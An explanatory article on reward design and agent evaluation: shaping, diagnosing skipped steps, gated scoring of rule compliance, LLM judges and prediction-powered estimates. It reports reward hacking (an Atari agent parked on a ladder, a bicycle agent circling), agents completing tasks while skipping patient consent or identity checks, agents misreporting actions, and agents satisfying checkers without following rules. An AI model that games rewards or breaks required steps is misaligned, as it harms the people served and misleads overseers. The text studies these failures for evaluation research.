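A reward model can end up rewarding intermediate steps without anyone intending it. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they tend to choose the one that ends closer to success, even if neither clip shows success. The usual way of fitting a reward model assumes that these choices depend only on rewards earned within the clips, so the model rewards being close to success.

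Marklund and colleagues prove an extreme version of this. The *value* of a state is the reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. If people compare single moves and judge them by the value of the states they lead to, the learned reward equals that value, apart from a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward combines true reward and value. With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, their formulas imply that a proxy that is 93 percent true reward and 7 percent value is enough to keep the agent in the intermediate state.

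The best-known example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards. In some runs they froze the reward model, so it received no new feedback. They report that with the frozen model, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder to reach the first key, but according to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

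Human foresight may not have caused this failure. Ibarz and colleagues took the frozen reward models from the best of several runs, which only the experiments with simulated labels had. Those labels were based on the game's score within each clip, not on anyone's expectations about what would come next. Ibarz and colleagues point instead to timing, because their reward models matched the true reward less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and an agent can exploit a reward that the model gives slightly too early. Rewarding the agent at the top of the ladder for the key just beyond it would be an error of this kind.

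Human annotators caused a related problem by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback. If labelling continued during training, annotators could mark down an exploit once it became common.

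### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to encourage intermediate steps without changing which policies are best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which represents how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

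One way to reward intermediate steps is to give the agent a bonus for reaching a more promising state and take it back when the agent leaves. If the bonus is not taken back, the agent can earn it repeatedly by leaving and returning. In a 1998 experiment that Marklund and colleagues recount, an agent steering a bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination, with no penalty for moving away, and it learned to circle the destination indefinitely.

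The repayments make the bonuses cancel over a trajectory. With discounting, the first three add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, and the total after T steps is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as the trajectory continues, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and cannot change how they rank. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but that no policy can raise its total by looping.

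In the three-state example, suppose the intermediate state has a potential of 10, the other two have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting. The agent receives a bonus of 10 when it enters the intermediate state, nothing while it stays there, and −10 when it leaves for the goal. Its total bonus never exceeds 10, however long it runs, so the long-run averages remain 0.19 for pursuing the goal and −1 for staying in the intermediate state.

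Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the environment, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of bonus for moving between states won't make a worse policy optimal. Paying for a milestone only once prevents the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which trajectory scores highest. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step and can reach the goal in 4 steps directly, or in 8 steps if it first picks up a key it doesn't need. A one-time bonus of 5 for the key raises the longer route's score from −8 to −3, which beats the direct route's −4.

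Potential-based shaping cannot correct a reward R that leaves out a required step, because it doesn't change which policies are best. If the best policy under R issues refunds without asking the customer, it will still be the best policy after shaping, so the designer has to change R itself.

### Why the guarantee fails for a one-step learner

The cancellation is incomplete if training stops each episode after H steps, because a term γ^H·Φ(s_H) remains. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this term depends on the final state and therefore on the policy. In the three-state example, an agent could finish in the intermediate state and keep its 10 points. Designers can prevent this by treating the potential as zero when the episode ends.

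For a learner that looks only one step ahead, the horizon ends after every action. It counts the bonus for entering a state but ignores the later repayment. Since −Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the learner picks the action with the highest expected value of

r(s, a) + γ·Φ(s′)

With the potentials above, this learner leaves the common state, because moving has an expected bonus of 0.1 and staying has none. Once it reaches the intermediate state, staying earns a bonus of 0 and moving earns −10, so it stays forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step. The same potentials were harmless for ordinary RL. Setting the final potential to zero would not help, because every action in a state s would then get the same bonus, −Φ(s), and the shaping would not influence the learner's choices.

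A one-step learner needs potentials that take the future into account. *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) shows that if Φ equals each state's value under the best policy, the best one-step choice is also the best choice overall. Relative to the common state, these values are 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal, so a one-step learner would move on to the goal. In MONA, this foresight has to come from the overseer's approval.

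Small errors in the potentials can cause large losses. If Φ differs from the true value by δ, Sun and colleagues prove that a one-step learner can lose an amount on the order of δ·γ/(1 − γ), which is 9δ when γ = 0.9. For a learner that looks k > 1 steps ahead, the loss is at most on the order of δ·γ^k/(1 − γ^k), which is about 0.5δ for k = 10 and the same γ. Both results omit constant factors, so they show how the loss changes with the horizon but not its exact size.

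### Finding out why the agent skipped a step

The kind of step an agent skips determines whether the omission should count. To fix the omission, developers also need to know why the agent skipped the step. The reward may give the agent no incentive to take it, the agent may never have explored far enough to discover the benefit, or it may be unable to carry out the step.

Ibarz and colleagues found a likely case of missing incentive in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine has to surface for oxygen. Their agents never learned to surface. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agent and replaced it with a small penalty, and the extra time for shooting enemies was worth more than the penalty. An agent trained on the true reward scored 12,400, while one trained on the learned reward scored 500. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the first agent received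 true rewards throughout training, while the second had feedback on less than 1 percent of its experience.

Hand-written policies, like those in Osei's cleaning grid, can reveal a missing incentive. If a policy that takes the intermediate step scores no higher on R than the trained agent, using the discount factor from training, the agent has no incentive under R to switch to it. In *τ-bench*, an agent that would have issued the right return anyway gets no extra reward for asking for confirmation. If training also applies even a small penalty for each message, the agent gets more reward by skipping the question.

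If R does favour the step, the agent may never have reached the benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent choosing random actions earns its first reward about once in every half a million steps. Salimans and Chen started their agent one jump away from the first key. Once it could reach the key reliably, they moved the starting point back to the ladder, then to the jump over a skull, and so on to the beginning.

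They also tested the idea on a simple cliff walk, in which one of two actions is correct at each step and the other makes the agent fall and start again. With N steps, random exploration takes on the order of 2^N attempts to reach the reward, while starting near the end and working backwards takes on the order of N² steps. For N = 20, that is about a million attempts compared with 400 steps. If an agent learns a task this way and can then complete it from the normal start, it had the ability and the incentive, and poor exploration explains its earlier failure.

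Starting the agent after the step tests whether it can use what the step provides. Suppose an agent never collects a key. If the evaluator gives it the key and it still earns no more reward, it cannot yet use the key, and a bonus for collecting one would not solve the problem. If it instead opens the door and finishes the level, its difficulty is getting the key.

These probes require a simulator that can restart from any point, and they can take a lot of computation. Salimans and Chen used 128 graphics processors for two weeks, so they could not repeat the run to see how consistent the result was. Their method worked much less well on some other games, including Pitfall. An agent that fails even with an easier start may therefore still be able to learn the step with a different training method or a larger network.

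The evaluator can also reward the step in a separate diagnostic run, giving the bonus only once per episode so that the agent does not stop to collect it repeatedly. If the agent learns the step, it has the ability. The evaluator can then continue training on R alone. A step that R reinforces should persist, and one that only the bonus reinforced should fade, although a habit that does not reduce R may last a long time. The table shows the results to expect from each cause.

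| Probe | No incentive | Too little exploration | No ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score a policy that takes the step on R | No higher than the agent | Higher than the agent | Higher than the agent |
| Start just before the step and train on R | Agent still skips it | Agent learns it | Agent still fails |
| Start just before the step and pay for it | Agent learns it | Agent learns it | Agent still fails |
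| Remove the payment and continue on R | Step tends to fade | Step persists | Not applicable |

Potential-based shaping can serve as a further check because it leaves the best policies unchanged. If the agent starts taking a step under shaping and keeps taking it, exploration was probably the problem. A negative result is less informative because poorly chosen settings can hide an exploration problem. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards.

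More than one cause may apply, and the diagnosis should not change the score. Suppose one customer-service agent skips confirmation because R does not reward it, and another skips it because it cannot keep track of the conversation. Both skipped a step the company required, so both should receive the same deduction on the ideal test. Correcting the reward should help the first agent but will not help the second. The evaluator should also exclude the diagnostic runs from the comparison between methods, because the agents had extra help in those runs.

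## Scoring required steps alongside outcomes

When an outcome-only metric leaves out a required step, such as asking a customer to confirm a refund, the evaluator has to decide how much to lower the score if the agent skips that step.

### Three ways to combine the scores

A *gate* gives a run credit only if it reaches the outcome and breaks no rule. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use websites, calls the result "completion under policy". For each run, it equals

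C · (1 if the run has no violations, otherwise 0)

where C is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not. A *weighted sum* subtracts a price for breaking the rules:

C − λ · V

Here V is 1 if the run contains a violation, and λ is the penalty for a violation, measured in completed tasks. *Separate reporting* gives the completion rate and the violation rate without combining them.

In this invented example, each agent attempts 100 tasks and breaks rules only in runs that it completes.

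| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 90 | 60 |
| Completed with a violation | 40 | 6 |
| Score under the gate | 50 | 54 |
| Weighted sum with λ = 0.5 | 70 | 57 |

B scores higher than A under the gate. Under the sum, the two tie when λ is about 0.88, and A scores higher when λ is below that. At λ = 1 the sum gives the same scores as the gate, because a completed run with a violation then scores the same as a failure.

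The designer can therefore set λ by deciding whether a run that broke the rule is better or worse than one that achieved nothing. If it is better, λ should be below 1 and the gate is too strict. If it is worse, for example because the agent sent medical records to the wrong clinic, λ should be above 1 and the gate is too lenient.

A gate also hides violations in failed runs. An agent that leaks the records and then fails to book the appointment scores 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. *ST-WebAgentBench* makes up for this by also reporting plain completion and how often each type of violation occurs across all tasks.

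*NAQD Env* (2026), which tests whether agents stop when they lose permission to act, reports its measures separately and does not rank models by an overall score. To compare two agents overall, readers have to decide how heavily to penalize broken rules relative to completed tasks, unless one agent both completes more tasks and breaks fewer rules, since that agent scores higher under any penalty above zero.

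### Fourteen agents in patient advocacy

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases derived from real ones. In each case, the agent helps a patient obtain care, for instance by arranging a new walker. A program checks whether the agent had permission for each action, had evidence to support it and avoided prohibited conduct. The researchers kept a case only if their software found a way to achieve every required outcome without breaking these rules.

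Of 1,974 runs, 46.7 percent reached every required outcome, and 33.8 percent did so without breaking a rule. Of the 254 runs that reached every required outcome but broke a rule, 164 lacked a necessary permission, usually the patient's consent. The table gives counts for five of the models, with 141 runs each.

| Model | Completed | Completed, but broke a rule | Completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
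| Claude Opus 5 | 115 | 41 (36%) | 74 |
| Grok 4.6 | 93 | 19 (20%) | 74 |
| Kimi K3 | 87 | 35 (40%) | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 77 | 31 (40%) | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 76 | 11 (14%) | 65 |

Claude Opus 5 leads Grok 4.6 by almost 16 percentage points on completion, but the two tie under the gate. Kimi K3 drops from fourth place to joint seventh and GLM-5.2 from sixth to ninth, while GPT-5.6 Terra rises from seventh to fifth. With only 47 cases, the benchmark cannot reliably separate the top six models under the gate, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

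Readers who disagree with the gate can use the same counts to apply their own penalty, λ, to violations in completed runs. Claude Opus 5 beats Grok 4.6 if λ is below 1 and loses to it if λ is above 1. GPT-5.6 Terra overtakes Claude Opus 5 only when λ exceeds 1.3. Grok 4.6 beats Kimi K3 whatever the penalty, because it completed more runs and broke rules in fewer of them.

Violations also rose with difficulty. Among completed runs, 11 percent broke a rule in light cases, 24 percent in standard cases and 45 percent in hard ones. Part of this rise comes from how difficulty is defined. It counts the permissions that an agent lacks at the start, and each one is another chance to break a rule. Seven of the hard cases also raised the rate. Agents completed 52 runs of these cases and broke a rule in all of them, almost always by missing the same permission. Without those seven, the rate for hard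 cases would be about 34 percent.

The agents do not seem to have broken rules to save effort. Completed runs with a violation averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those without one, and were usually longer even when the model and the case were the same. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a safe route in advance, the share of runs that passed the gate rose from 29.8 to 91.5 percent for one and from 44.0 to 97.2 percent for the other. Both models could therefore carry out the required steps. But a safe route includes every consent the agent needs, so this experiment does not show whether the models would have asked for consent if they had found the rest of the route themselves.

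The gated scores may still be too generous because they exclude another 134 rules of conduct that the cases contain but a program cannot check.

### A gate with six conditions

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) applies a broader gate to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. It multiplies the benchmark's success score by six factors, each 0 or 1, so an agent that fails on any of them scores 0. The agent has to follow the company's policy, describe that policy correctly, claim only actions it took, report data accurately, respect the customer's stated wishes and answer the customer's questions. A language model judges all six.

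| Model | Retail success | Retail, gated | Airline success | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The gate rejected between 27 and 78 percent of the reported successes, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success but lower under the gate. The gate did not change the ranking in airline.

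Each added condition makes a gate stricter. An agent with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of six independent conditions meets all six only 74 percent of the time. The share of successes a gate rejects therefore depends on its rules as well as on the agents. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, applied a set of coded security rules to AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and found that most successful runs already complied. The share also depends on the environment. In *NFTBench* (2026), where agents carry out transactions with digital tokens, a check of the final state accepted only 63 of 3,195 runs that a full check rejected.

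### When a trivial breach sinks a sound run

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) describe AgentPex, a tool that uses language models to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check its runs against them. They examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a perfect score on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. AgentPex found a violation in 48 of them, so only 10 would pass if passing also required no detected violations.

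The most common violation was sending the customer a message and calling a tool at the same time, which the instructions forbade. It accounted for 449 of the 723 violations that AgentPex recorded for this model and occurred in 128 of the model's 140 runs, including unsuccessful ones. A gate on this rule alone would fail all 128 runs, however well the agent had served the customer. OpenAI's o4-mini never broke the rule, but it was the only one of three models tested that changed customers' accounts without first verifying who they were.

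Few companies would object if a message arrived together with a tool call and everything else stayed the same, so sending them separately is probably not a required step. A message could do harm if it announces a refund before the tool has confirmed it, because the refund might fail. The evaluator can score such an announcement as a false statement.

In one run, a customer asked the agent to find overlapping flights and cancel the two she chose. The agent cancelled the right ones, and the database recorded both refunds. AgentPex found that the agent had combined messages with tool calls four times, made four subjective or overly polite remarks, and failed to look up the reservations again afterwards. AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100, whereas a strict gate would give it 0.

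### Setting levels of severity

AgentPex scores each group of rules from 0 to 100 and gives it a weight of 3, 2 or 1. The final score is either the weighted average or the lowest score among the critical groups, whichever is smaller. This prevents good results elsewhere from offsetting a critical failure.

However, AgentPex mostly assigns these weights by the type of rule rather than by the harm a breach could do. The ban on subjective comments is in a critical group, while a rule about verifying identity before changing an account is in a less important group that covers the order of actions. Suppose the two critical groups, each with a weight of 3, score 100 and 85. Two other groups, each with a weight of 2, score 100 and 60, the latter because the agent skipped an identity check. The weighted average is 87.5, so the final score is 85, the same as if the agent had checked the customer's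 identity. Sharma and colleagues also point out that the same rule can fall into two groups, in which case the agent loses points twice for one mistake.

*GroundEval* (2026) uses a softer gate. It multiplies the score by (1 − v)², where v is the share of tool calls that break a rule, so an agent that breaks rules in half its calls keeps a quarter of its score. One unauthorised disclosure among 4 calls leaves 56 percent of the score, but the same disclosure among 20 calls leaves 90 percent. An agent trained on this score could raise it by padding its runs with harmless calls.

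*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) classifies conditions by what a breach means for the work, with critical conditions ranked highest. A process condition is one that an agent could ignore and still produce a correct result. An administrative condition concerns whether the grader can read the result. For example, an agent may save the right values in "result.csv" when the grader looks for "results.csv". The condition counts as critical if the instructions gave the file name. Otherwise, a score of zero misrepresents the work.

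An evaluator can set a severity level for each rule by asking the designer how bad a breach is compared with a failed run. If a breach is about as bad as failing the task, the evaluator can count the run as failed. For worse breaches, the evaluator can deduct more than the value of one completed task, and for milder ones, a small amount. If the evaluator publishes the number of breaches of each rule, readers can recalculate the scores with different deductions.

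### Mistakes by judges

Many required steps are hard to check with a program, so evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5, which was also one of the three agents they compared. They read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as successes with a violation, and confirmed all but about seven. False alarms were therefore rare in those runs, but the check did not measure how many violations the judge missed. The full check also covered only airline tasks, while the agents' ranking changed on retail tasks.

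The judge in *PROBE* (2026) did much worse. Two people labelled 208 possible breaches of four policies and disagreed on only one. On the other 207, they found 42 violations. The judge reported 159, of which 121 were false alarms, and missed 4 of the 42. For one policy that the paper rates as critical, every violation the judge reported was a false alarm.

Adding conditions to a gate makes it reject more compliant runs, because each condition can raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly reports a violation 2 percent of the time on each of six independent conditions, the gate will reject 11 percent of the runs that broke no rule.

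In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), even human annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 65 to 74 percent of cases. No automated evaluator matched the human verdicts better than simply assuming that every run complied. The paper suggests turning each clause of a policy into a condition that a program can check, and handling the parts open to interpretation separately.

According to *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it scores, so a rate measured on one agent may not hold for another. To correct a judge's scores, an evaluator therefore needs checked runs from every agent being compared.

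### Rules that change after the runs

Even a program that checks rules without error depends on someone deciding what each rule means. *NOMOS* (2026) scored the same retail runs under two readings of a rule about customer confirmation. The share of runs that succeeded without a violation was 41.0 percent under the stricter reading and 47.1 percent under the reading that accepts one confirmation for a batch of changes. With a safeguard that blocked forbidden actions, the share was 47.8 percent under both readings. The safeguard therefore appeared to add 6.8 points under the stricter reading and 0.7 under the other.

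Evaluators often notice such ambiguities only when they read the runs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) uses the term *criteria drift* for people changing their criteria as they see more outputs. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) describes adding rulings for cases its original patterns of misconduct did not settle. One ruling reclassified 33 runs by nine models as violations and raised Claude Opus 5.5's violation rate from 17 to 22 percent.

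The benchmark applied each ruling to every model and every run, which avoids obvious favouritism. But people write rulings only for behaviour they notice, so an agent can escape a ruling if nobody spots its misbehaviour. Evaluators can reduce this problem by refining the rules on a first batch of runs with the models' names hidden, then scoring a new batch without changing the rules again. If new runs are too expensive, evaluators can report scores under both the original and revised rules.

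AgentPex carries a related risk because a language model predicts which steps each run should contain. In the example with the overlapping flights, one such prediction was that the agent should look up the reservations again. Sharma and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that a tool can fail without reporting an error. The second lookup is a sensible precaution, but the airline should decide whether to require it.

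### Deployed agents and training methods

The rankings above compare finished models, so they support conclusions about agents as people would deploy them. Outcome scores alone can overstate how often an agent's work is acceptable, because an agent can complete a task without following the rules. *AgentLTL* (2026) found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave correct answers without following the required procedure, while Qwen3-Next-80B often followed the procedure but got the answer wrong.

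These studies cannot show which training method leads to fewer violations. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra come from different companies and differ in much more than their training rewards, so nobody can attribute the difference between 36 and 14 percent to the reward.

The comparison in Shen's *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) can support such a conclusion. Every training run started from the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and only the reward differed between runs. In one set of tasks, the agent had a limited allowance of requests to an outside service and could get more work done by exceeding it. The table shows results under the limited allowance.

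| | Before training | Trained on task reward | Trained on task reward minus a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the minimum goal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work completed, from 0 to 1 | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Reached the goal without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |

The three versions would score the same on a test of the minimum goal, and the one that broke the rules in three-quarters of its runs would score highest on a test of work completed. Shen also works out that the penalty must exceed the difference between the highest reward available by breaking a rule and the highest available without breaking one. If these rewards are 1.0 and 0.7, breaking the rule remains the best policy with any penalty below 0.3.

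In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on terminal tasks and penalised destructive commands. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode under an outcome-only reward to 0.66 with the penalty. The corresponding success rates were 12 and 10 percent, which are too low to show whether the penalty would reduce performance in a more capable agent. When Li and Shi removed the outcome reward and kept only the penalty, task success fell to zero because the safest policy was to do nothing. A low violation rate can therefore reflect inactivity, so it is hard to interpret without the completion rate.

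Yu trained agents to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. The agents in the main comparison started from the same model and learned from the same good examples, but they were given different bad examples to avoid. Agents trained to avoid examples that broke a rule broke one themselves in 10.3 percent of test runs, compared with 31.9 percent for agents trained to avoid examples that failed without breaking a rule.

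In Yu's study, the program that chose the bad examples also counted violations in the test. Shen used the same kind of check for both the penalty and the evaluation. Agents in both studies may therefore have learned to satisfy the check without following the rule. Yu also used the benchmark's own record of successful attacks, which played no part in training these versions. Successful attacks fell from 12.4 percent before training to 0.5 percent with rule-breaking bad examples and to 6.5 percent with the other bad examples.

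## Estimating true performance when only some runs can be checked

A skilled programmer may need an hour to decide whether an agent has really repaired a program, while a test suite takes seconds. If careful inspection is the only way to measure R*, an evaluator may have time to inspect only 100 of 1,000 runs. An estimate based on the test scores for all 1,000 runs includes the error in R, while an estimate based on the 100 inspected runs is unbiased but imprecise.

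### Correcting the cheap score

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two kinds of evidence. In its simplest form, which survey statisticians already knew as the difference estimator, the method uses the checked runs to estimate the error in the cheap score:

estimate = average cheap score on all runs + average of (true score − cheap score) on the checked runs

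Suppose 80 percent of 1,000 runs pass an automatic test. The evaluator inspects 100 runs chosen at random, of which 80 passed, and finds that 20 of the passes are false and all 20 failures are real. The true success rate in the sample is therefore 20 percentage points below the test's pass rate, so the estimate for all 1,000 runs is 80 − 20 = 60 percent.

The standard error of this estimate is

√( variance of cheap score / number of runs + variance of difference / number of checked runs )

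A pass rate of 0.8 has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The difference is −1 in a fifth of the checked runs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is also 0.16. The standard error is √(0.16/1000 + 0.16/100), or about 4.2 points. The 100 checked runs alone would also give an estimate of 60 percent, but its standard error would be √(0.24/100), or 4.9 points. An evaluator would need about 136 checked runs to reach 4.2 points without the proxy scores. This formula applies when the checked runs are separate from the 1,000; if they are among the 1,000, the standard error is about 4.1 points.

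The correction works however inaccurate the proxy score is, because the second average estimates the error in the first. But it requires a random sample. If reviewers pick runs that look suspicious, they will find too many false passes and the estimate will be too low. The evaluator also has to finalize the proxy score before looking at the checked runs. An evaluator who rewrites a judge's instructions until its verdicts match the reviewers' on those 100 runs can no longer use those runs to measure the judge's error.

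A bad proxy score can make the estimate less precise than using the checked runs alone. Suppose 15 of the 20 runs that failed the test in the checked sample had really succeeded. Three-quarters of both the passes and the failures would then be real successes, so the test result would not help predict success. The corrected estimate would have a standard error of 6.0 points, compared with 4.3 for the checked runs alone. Multiplying the proxy score by a well-chosen weight λ wherever it appears in the formula avoids this problem. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this refinement to compare systems. The best λ is 0 for the useless test, which leaves only the checked runs. In the original example it is about 0.68, which lowers the standard error to 4.0.

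According to *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026), earlier work showed that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, such corrections can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

### Choosing which runs to check

In the first example, all the errors were among the passing runs. If the evaluator had known this in advance and used all 100 checks on passes, the standard error would have been about 3.6 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also proposes dividing the checks between types of response to shorten the confidence interval. But checking no failures is risky, because the audits of coding benchmarks found many tests that reject correct work.

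An evaluator can check some kinds of run more often than others, provided they weight each result by the inverse of that run's chance of being checked. If the evaluator checks half of the passing runs with unusual file activity and a tenth of the other passing runs, each false pass found in the first group counts as 2 and each one found in the second counts as 10.

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) uses the same weighting during training. A strong checker inspects a random share p of the answers that a weak checker passed. If a passed answer normally gets reward a and a hack should get c, each hack the strong checker catches gets a + (c − a)/p. With a = 1, c = 0 and p = 0.1, a caught hack gets −9. The other 90% of hacks are not inspected and get 1 each, so hacks get 0 on average.

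### Separate samples for separate methods

Each method needs its own correction, estimated from a checked sample of its own runs. A single correction estimated from a mixed sample would subtract the same number from every score and leave the ranking unchanged, even if one method exploits the metric far more than the others. In this invented example, the evaluator checks 100 runs of each method.

| | Method A | Method B |
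|---|---|---|
| Runs that pass | 80% | 75% |
| False passes, as a share of all runs | 25% | 5% |
| Estimate with a pooled correction of 15 points | 65% | 60% |
| Estimate with separate corrections | 55% | 70% |

With 1,000 proxy scores for each method, B's 15-point lead has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Other shared corrections can make estimates worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large judge the answers of two smaller language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known correct answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's.

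| Method of estimation | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate prediction-powered corrections | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction divides the difference in scores by the judge's Youden index, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. The index was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing the score difference of −12.7 points by 0.38 gives about −33. Since Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points, the correction increased the error from 17.5 points to 37.8.

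Separate corrections identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead, and their interval narrowly excluded the true value. Fiedler advises weakening the claim when the judge is this poor, rather than looking for the estimator with the most favourable result. A shared correction can be wrong even when both models have similar indexes. On mathematics questions, the difference between the two indexes could have been due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was 0.3 points ahead.

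### Pairing tasks and repeating training

Checking both methods on the same tasks usually makes a comparison more precise, because a hard task lowers both scores. Suppose reviewers check methods A and B on 100 tasks and find that both succeed on 55, only A succeeds on 15, only B succeeds on 5, and neither succeeds on 25. A succeeds on 70 tasks and B on 60, so A leads by 10 points. The standard error of that lead is 4.4 points if the evaluator compares the methods task by task, and 6.7 points if the results are treated as two independent samples.

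Gao, Sicilia and Shi apply the prediction-powered correction to these paired differences. When proxy scores are plentiful, the share of human checks they save is roughly the squared correlation between the proxy and true differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36 percent of the checks, and one of 0.3 saves only about 9 percent. A negative correlation of the same size saves as many, since the checked runs reveal its direction. A proxy score that mostly reflects task difficulty may track true performance well and still save few checks, because difficulty cancels out of the differences. In theory, pairing can be more or less efficient than not pairing, but it was generally better on the six machine-translation datasets they studied.

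These quantities also help evaluators decide how many tasks to check. In the example above, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point lead requires about 150 checked tasks, or about 95 if the correlation is 0.6. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for such calculations.

An interval based on one trained policy describes that policy rather than the method that produced it. Suppose true performance is near 60 percent and varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the evaluator can check 300 runs per method. Checking 300 runs from one seed gives a standard error of 6.6 points for the method's average performance. Checking 100 runs from each of three seeds reduces it to 4.5 points, and checking 50 from each of six seeds reduces it to 3.7 points. An evaluator who used one seed and ignored the variation between seeds would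 report a standard error of 2.8 points, wrongly making that estimate look the most precise.

Researchers should also state what their error bars measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) plots averages over ten seeds with a band of one standard deviation, which shows how much individual runs vary. The standard error of the average is about a third as wide. In these experiments, the checker accepted more and more answers, while the share of correct answers eventually fell. A correction measured early in training would have been out of date by the end, so the checked runs should come from the final policy.

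### What maintainers would accept

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how far automated test results overstate the value of AI-written code. Software projects have maintainers, who decide which changes to merge. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. On average, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7.

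That figure includes an adjustment for disagreement among reviewers. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which changes came from people. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR divided every merge rate by 0.68. A merge rate of 34 percent therefore becomes 50 percent. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 34.9 points.

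METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty in the 68 percent. That figure comes from 47 changes, so its standard error is about 7 points, and the adjusted rate of 50 percent could easily be 45 or 56. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject sound AI-written changes as often as sound human-written ones.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompting or a round of comments might have fixed many of the faults.

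METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. When they reviewed 31 such changes, they found valid work on only one of the 27 tasks involved, but METR had not chosen these changes at random. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many faulty tests in tasks that its model often failed. If the tests wrongly rejected more changes than METR's small check suggests, the true gap is smaller than 24 points.

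The gap also varied between projects. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, so a correction estimated on one project could be badly wrong for another.

METR converted both sets of results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes by the automated score, second to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50 minutes. By the maintainers' decisions, GPT-5's horizon was 2 minutes, tied for the lowest of the five models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 8 minutes. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The estimates do fit METR's finding that GPT-5's code quality, which the automatic tests do not measure, was substantially worse than that of the other four models, all from Anthropic.

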